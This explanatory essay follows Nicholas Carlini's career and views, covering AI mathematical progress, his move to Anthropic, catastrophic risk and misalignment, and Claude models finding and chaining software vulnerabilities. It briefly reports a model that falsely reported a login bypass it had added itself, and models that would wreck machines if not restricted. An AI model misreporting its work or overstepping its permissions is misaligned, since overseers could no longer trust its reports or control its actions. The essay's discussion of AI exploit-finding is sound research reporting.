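| Models can't produce new knowledge | Perhaps the last barrier | Claude helped to prove something that nobody knew how to prove |

The last limit was that models could only ever do what people already know how to do. A determined sceptic could defend it by crediting Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But no person knew how to produce this proof, with or without help. The sceptic could also argue that the proof only combines existing ideas. Carlini had already answered that what people call new is usually an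 old idea applied to a different problem, which is also why he found this limit so hard to state precisely.

Carlini had also asked sceptics to write down the *smallest* demonstration that would impress them. As an example of an absurdly high bar, he wrote that anyone would be impressed by a model that settled whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was resolved twenty months later.

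It is now much harder to argue for the plateau than it was in March 2025. The proof is weaker evidence for the other future, because mathematics suits these models unusually well. The training method behind r1 depends on recognising right answers, and a computer can check a proof in Lean more easily than a legal strategy or a hiring decision. Carlini's forecast covered most useful thinking, and its three-to-five-year window ends in 2028 at the earliest.

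### The break with Google DeepMind

Carlini had announced his departure from Google DeepMind eight days before the essay. He had joined Google Brain for its open research. After Brain merged into DeepMind, he came to believe that the leadership no longer supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do. Getting approval to publish had become much harder, and he had only managed to write his papers by being willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and criticized only the leadership.

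He traced the dispute to two beliefs about publication that the leadership did not share. The first was that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in little time and no single organisation can work it all out. The second was that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without public relations gloss or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He gave his colleagues the details of his complaints but left them out of the public version. Outsiders therefore have only his general account, and cannot tell from it whether DeepMind was suppressing inconvenient results or applying the sort of review that any large company applies.

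Carlini's belief in openness follows from how he thinks people should test safety claims. If a defence earns trust by surviving skilled attackers, those attackers have to be able to read about it and publish what they find. But published attacks also help criminals. In March 2026, in the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*, he compared the discovery that models can find software flaws to the discovery of Spectre, a weakness in computer processors. He said the world was nicer before anyone knew about it, but it was a true fact, and the best he could do was measure such things and talk about them loudly. That is a good answer when others would soon find the same flaw, but a weaker one when a paper gives attackers a working method before anyone has a fix.

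### The terms of the move

Carlini spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a university post and a new security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders. He gave three reasons for choosing Anthropic. The most important was that he could influence the design of large models before release by working at a company that trains them. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising other people on theirs. Finally, the choice was easy to reverse, because he could leave Anthropic after two months without causing problems for anyone else, whereas a nonprofit or a university would need two or three years of commitment.

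Carlini had spent more than twenty hours talking with people at Anthropic, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and was fairly confident that they cared about the same safety problems he did. As he understood its policy, Anthropic keeps its work on training and products private but publishes safety research, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received special assurances that another researcher might not get. "Never trust a company completely," he wrote, because what matters is what its people want and what its processes make easy. His statements about Anthropic's safety work since then are those of an employee, though he has criticized its classifiers as "very much a patch."

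Carlini planned to stay at Anthropic for a year and then reassess. In March 2025 he did not expect fully general AI within two or three years, but he wrote that if it looked possible a year later, he should probably rethink the decision completely.

When he recorded the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast on March 19, 2026, almost exactly a year after starting at Anthropic, he was still there and saw no end to the models' improvement over the next six to twelve months. "Scaling works," he said, adding that this was unfortunate and that he hadn't wanted to believe it. He gave an example from his own research, a program he had written in late 2024 that let language models try to break machine learning defences. He had to restrict those models to editing six files and running three commands, because with any more freedom they would wreck the machine. When he ran the program again in March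 2026, the restrictions got in the way, because the new models were trying to start background jobs so that they could read code while they waited.

Carlini stayed at Anthropic after the year ended. In late April, Risky Business introduced him as being from Anthropic in its *Feature Interview* (2026). In June, Willison relayed a report by the news site Axios that Carlini was one of three Anthropic staff meeting the US Commerce Department about the government's action against the company's models. These dates don't show whether he carried out the complete rethink he had planned, but his reason for having influence inside a company had grown stronger as the models improved.

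## Which catastrophic risks does Carlini take seriously, and what can security research do about them?

In October 2025, seven months after joining Anthropic, Carlini gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Models. He didn't talk about adversarial examples, the subject he was known for, though he didn't regret the eight years he had spent on them. An extended version of the talk, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), covers the harms that language models cause because they work, and leaves out products that don't do what their sellers promise. It starts with electricity prices near data centres and a chatbot that deletes a company's database, then moves on to a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, and then to lost jobs, surveillance, hacking, biological weapons and human extinction.

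Carlini answered the question in the title with "I don't know." He cautioned readers that he works for Anthropic, which trains these models, and that he would gain financially from their success. He believed he would quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits, and he said he was speaking for himself, not for the company.

### Present harms and future ones

Carlini compares the argument over which AI harms matter to a protest outside a coal power station. Some protesters live next door and breathe the ash, while others live far away and worry about the climate decades from now. Carlini thinks these two groups should work together against a third group, who want the electricity and don't care who the station harms.

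Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, don't see the two groups as natural allies. In a passage that Carlini quotes from their book, they write that people working on current harms start from civil and human rights, while people in AI safety start from "a place of concern about fake scenarios". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained more mildly in *AI Snake Oil* that existential risk distracts from more immediate harms. According to Carlini, Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the wording.

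Carlini has several reasons for refusing to choose. He wants to recruit people who currently make models more capable, rather than move people from one kind of safety work to the other. By his count, about 80% of that year's conference papers were about improving language models, and at most 20% had anything to do with safety. People also can't switch freely between problems. For example, Carlini knows no economics, so he won't be writing papers about the job market. He also thinks the world is so far from taking sensible precautions that progress on one kind of harm generally helps with the others.

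That last reason may not hold forever, and Carlini describes a case where it would fail. Some people who fear extinction want every computer chip to report its calculations to a government, to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous model. This proposal is reasonable if the alternative is that everyone dies, but to people who don't share that fear it looks like authoritarian surveillance. His reasons also work better for a researcher choosing a career than for a foundation with a fixed budget, which has to rank the risks regardless of what its applicants are good at.

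Carlini's ranking of these risks depends on how much he expects models to improve. If he knew that models were about to stop improving, he would advise people not to work on the more speculative risks, because today's models don't threaten humanity's existence. He would put more weight on the long-term risks if he knew that models would match people at every task within two years. In November 2025 he was as unsure which to expect as he had been in March. He was impressed that the best score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had risen from 55% to 92% in about a year, though he doubted that questions written for people measure the same skill in a model. Models have improved a great deal since then, so by his rule the long-term risks now deserve more weight than they did.

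### What Carlini thinks about misalignment

Misalignment means that a model consistently acts towards ends its developers did not intend. The consistency separates it from an accident. Carlini compares a misaligned model to Stockfish, a chess program that doesn't really want anything but plays towards a win from any position. The model might work towards some harm in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". Carlini disagrees with the book "for the most part". He also thinks the detailed scenario in *AI 2027*, in which an AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons, is coherent but quite unlikely. Yet he would "probably agree" that a machine better than people at absolutely everything might cause existential harm.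 He seems to think such harm is possible but not certain, and he may also doubt that such a machine is close. He doesn't say which step of the book's argument he thinks is wrong.

He is much clearer that people shouldn't dismiss the argument because it sounds like science fiction. Today's models would have sounded like science fiction five or ten years ago. He writes that anyone who thinks models won't cause this kind of harm should have scientific reasons, and should read the books to find out which half they disagree with. This is good advice, but he only partly follows it, because he says there are reasonable arguments against the book without giving any.

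Carlini also admits that he doesn't know how to do effective research on misalignment, and encourages anyone who does to try. Two or three years earlier, he had spent almost all of his time on adversarial examples and related attacks. By November 2025, he was spending about half of it on risks he would once have classed as science fiction. Both of the examples he gives are about people misusing models, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean he has come to share Yudkowsky's view. One is measuring how well models can automate hacking, and the other is preventing jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

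Other security specialists have responded to the fear of extinction by focusing on nearer-term problems. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports on Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over fears of runaway AI. The security experts in the article argue that the incidents already on record justify tighter oversight but not panic.

### When does a tool become a weapon?

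Carlini's instinct is to treat software as a tool, but he thinks restrictions should depend on how much harm a person could do. Nobody blames a debugger when someone uses it to develop an attack, and he would never restrict access to debuggers or hammers. He doesn't think people should be allowed to enrich uranium in their garages, though, even if uranium is also just a material.

Biology is his main example of how a model might cross that line. He has heard that a specialist could probably make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Society relies on people with enough training to do this having also learned why they shouldn't. A model could give the same ability to someone who has access to a laboratory but lacks that training. In November 2025 language models still felt like tools to Carlini, but he thought it would be irresponsible to promise that he would never regard them as weapons.

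This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Carlini follows his own advice to sceptics and writes down in advance what would change his mind. For example, he says he might support wide open-source release as long as the models can't easily help someone produce "something as harmful as a nuclear weapon". He adds that less restrictive statements would be better.

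The example shows that Carlini supports open release conditionally, which is less common than supporting or opposing it outright. But his condition is hard to apply. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add a safety classifier or withdraw the model when it discovers a danger. Nobody can recall parameters that people have already downloaded, so someone has to check the condition before release and allow for people retraining the model to remove its refusals. The bar is also very high, since a model that can break into most of the world's software might still be less dangerous than a nuclear weapon, depending on how people used it.

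### How the hacking forecast turned out

Carlini says that someone who wanted to attack a program used to have three choices: hire an expensive expert, reuse a flaw that someone else had found, or run a fuzzer, which feeds software large numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. Language models were becoming a fourth choice, better than a fuzzer and much cheaper than an expert.

His evidence was CyberGym, a benchmark from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley in which a model has to find known flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model scored around 13% when the group wrote its paper. By November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66% when given thirty attempts, so the rise reflects the extra attempts as well as a better model. Repeated attempts are fair here, though they would be cheating on most tests, because an attacker knows immediately whether an attack has worked and can keep trying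 until one does. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) puts the best score this year at over 85%.

Carlini expected that models would "soon" find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. His prediction about finding them came true in less than three months. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had found more than 500 in open-source software. Anthropic's staff or others had validated each one, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

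In March, Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that most of the 500 came from projects that fuzzers had already tested for a long time. His team had chosen these projects so that nobody could say the code was untested. The team then tried Firefox and sent its developer, Mozilla, 122 inputs that made the browser crash. Mozilla confirmed that all 122 were real bugs and listed 22 as security vulnerabilities. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, add that Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity. That is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as were fixed in Firefox in all of 2025, and the model found them in two weeks.

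A crash is easy to confirm, but many flaws don't cause one. Opus 4.6 also found the first critical flaw ever recorded in Ghost, a popular publishing system for websites, and wrote a working attack for it. The flaw would have let a stranger take over a site as its administrator. For cases like this, Carlini had a second copy of the model check the first one's report, and then checked the most serious findings by hand, because he was "still very paranoid the model is just going to lie to me". The most common false alarm was a shortcut past the login page that the model itself had added while testing and later reported as a security hole.

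Carlini presented some of this work that month in a talk called "Black-hat LLMs" at the Unprompted security conference. Conference Intel's *Black-hat LLMs* (2026) summarizes his message as being that language models are the biggest development in security since the internet. He had hundreds of possible bugs that he hadn't had time to validate. Some of the confirmed ones were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. He had never found bugs of that type before, but "with these language models, I have a bunch," he said, as quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

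He told the podcast that the trend interested him more than any particular bug. A year or so earlier, people had needed elaborate software around a model to get results like these, which kept out anyone unwilling to do the work. His team was now getting them with very simple instructions and a publicly available model.

People with no stake in Anthropic noticed the change as well. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said that AI-written security reports had gone from obvious "slop" to real reports within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them. One of Carlini's forecasts had become part of other people's daily workload in under six months, which counts against dismissing future harms as fake scenarios. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require models to do far more than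 find bugs.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find zero-day vulnerabilities and write attacks for them without human help. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public, and instead gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing to let them repair their software first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Within weeks, Anthropic and the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

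Repairs went much more slowly. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives the figures for open-source software as of May 22:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as valid in that review | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 1,129 sent without the extra review | 1,596 |
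| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Patched | 97 |

The outside firms found that about nine in ten of the candidates they reviewed were real, so false alarms were not the main problem. Maintainers had patched only 6% of the flaws reported to them, although some reports may have been too recent for them to have acted on. By October the total had passed 29,000 candidates, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic said the bottleneck was its own capacity to check findings.

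One way around this is to give attackers less to target, for instance by removing or disabling features nobody needs. Anthropic used Claude to look for opportunities to do this in 25 open-source projects, and the model flagged 493 issues. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who called this kind of reduction "the one thing that reliably works". Like the permission limits Carlini recommended for models that take actions, it works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

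Models kept improving. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (October 27, 2026), describes five attacks that an unreleased model built in the lab. Most real attacks on well-defended software must exploit several flaws in sequence, and until now only a few specialist teams could build such chains. Anthropic reported every flaw before publishing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux Exploits* (2026) compared the report with the public records.

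| Target | What an attacker could have done | Public record of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Run programs on a visitor's computer | Fixed October 20; Google credits Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes |
| Safari | Read a visitor's data from other websites | Fixed June 29 |
| Android | Copy data from a locked, stolen phone | None found; Anthropic says that Google has fixed it |
| Windows | Crash a server and keep it down | Fixed in April; the record names no finder |
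| Linux | Take full control of some servers remotely | Fixed October 15 |

By then, Google had also fixed 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported, all rated high or critical. Anthropic says its staff did little after the first prompt, but it doesn't break down what they did at each step. Those details matter for Carlini's worry about the barrier to entry, because a little expert help may greatly improve a model's results, and an amateur can't supply it.

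Mozilla, Google and the Linux developers have confirmed or repaired the flaws, and they gain nothing from flattering Anthropic, so their evidence establishes that the danger is real. Some suspicion of Anthropic's motives is still reasonable, because a company that calls its own model too dangerous to release is also advertising it. Whether Anthropic's way of handling the danger is the best one, or merely the one that suits the company, remains an open question.

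The October report is Anthropic's, not a statement of Carlini's views. Carlini was still speaking on these subjects in the summer. The Stanford Security Lab (2026) programme lists him as chair of a session on automatic vulnerability detection on June 24 and as keynote speaker in a session on failure modes the next day.

### Who should control the strongest models?

Restricting access to a model makes it harder to misuse, but it also leaves fewer people in control of it, which Carlini fears too. Whoever develops a language model controls what it writes, and therefore what its users read. In 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered questions about Israel and Palestine by searching for Musk's opinion and repeating it. Its developers said this was unintended and that they had fixed it. Carlini argued that the owner of a more popular model could push one person's views to hundreds of millions of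 people.

Carlini also worries about mass surveillance by governments. Tracking one person around a city used to take several people, so no state could follow everyone. A language model can read all the data an analyst would and write the reports. It will make mistakes, but Carlini doubts that they would stop an authoritarian government from using it.

In the essay, Carlini lists misuse and concentrated power separately and doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. Project Glasswing shows that they can conflict directly. To keep Mythos from criminals, one company chose who could use the best tool for finding flaws, and many of those it chose were among the world's largest companies. Willison, who often writes about the faults of AI products, thought the restriction sounded necessary. The restriction is easier to defend as a head start on fixing flaws than as a permanent arrangement,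 because small software projects that are left out have the same flaws and fewer people to fix them.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice. While the models were offline, Axios reported that one way to get them back was to make sure that nobody could jailbreak them. It added that this might be impossible, for reasons Carlini had spent a decade demonstrating.
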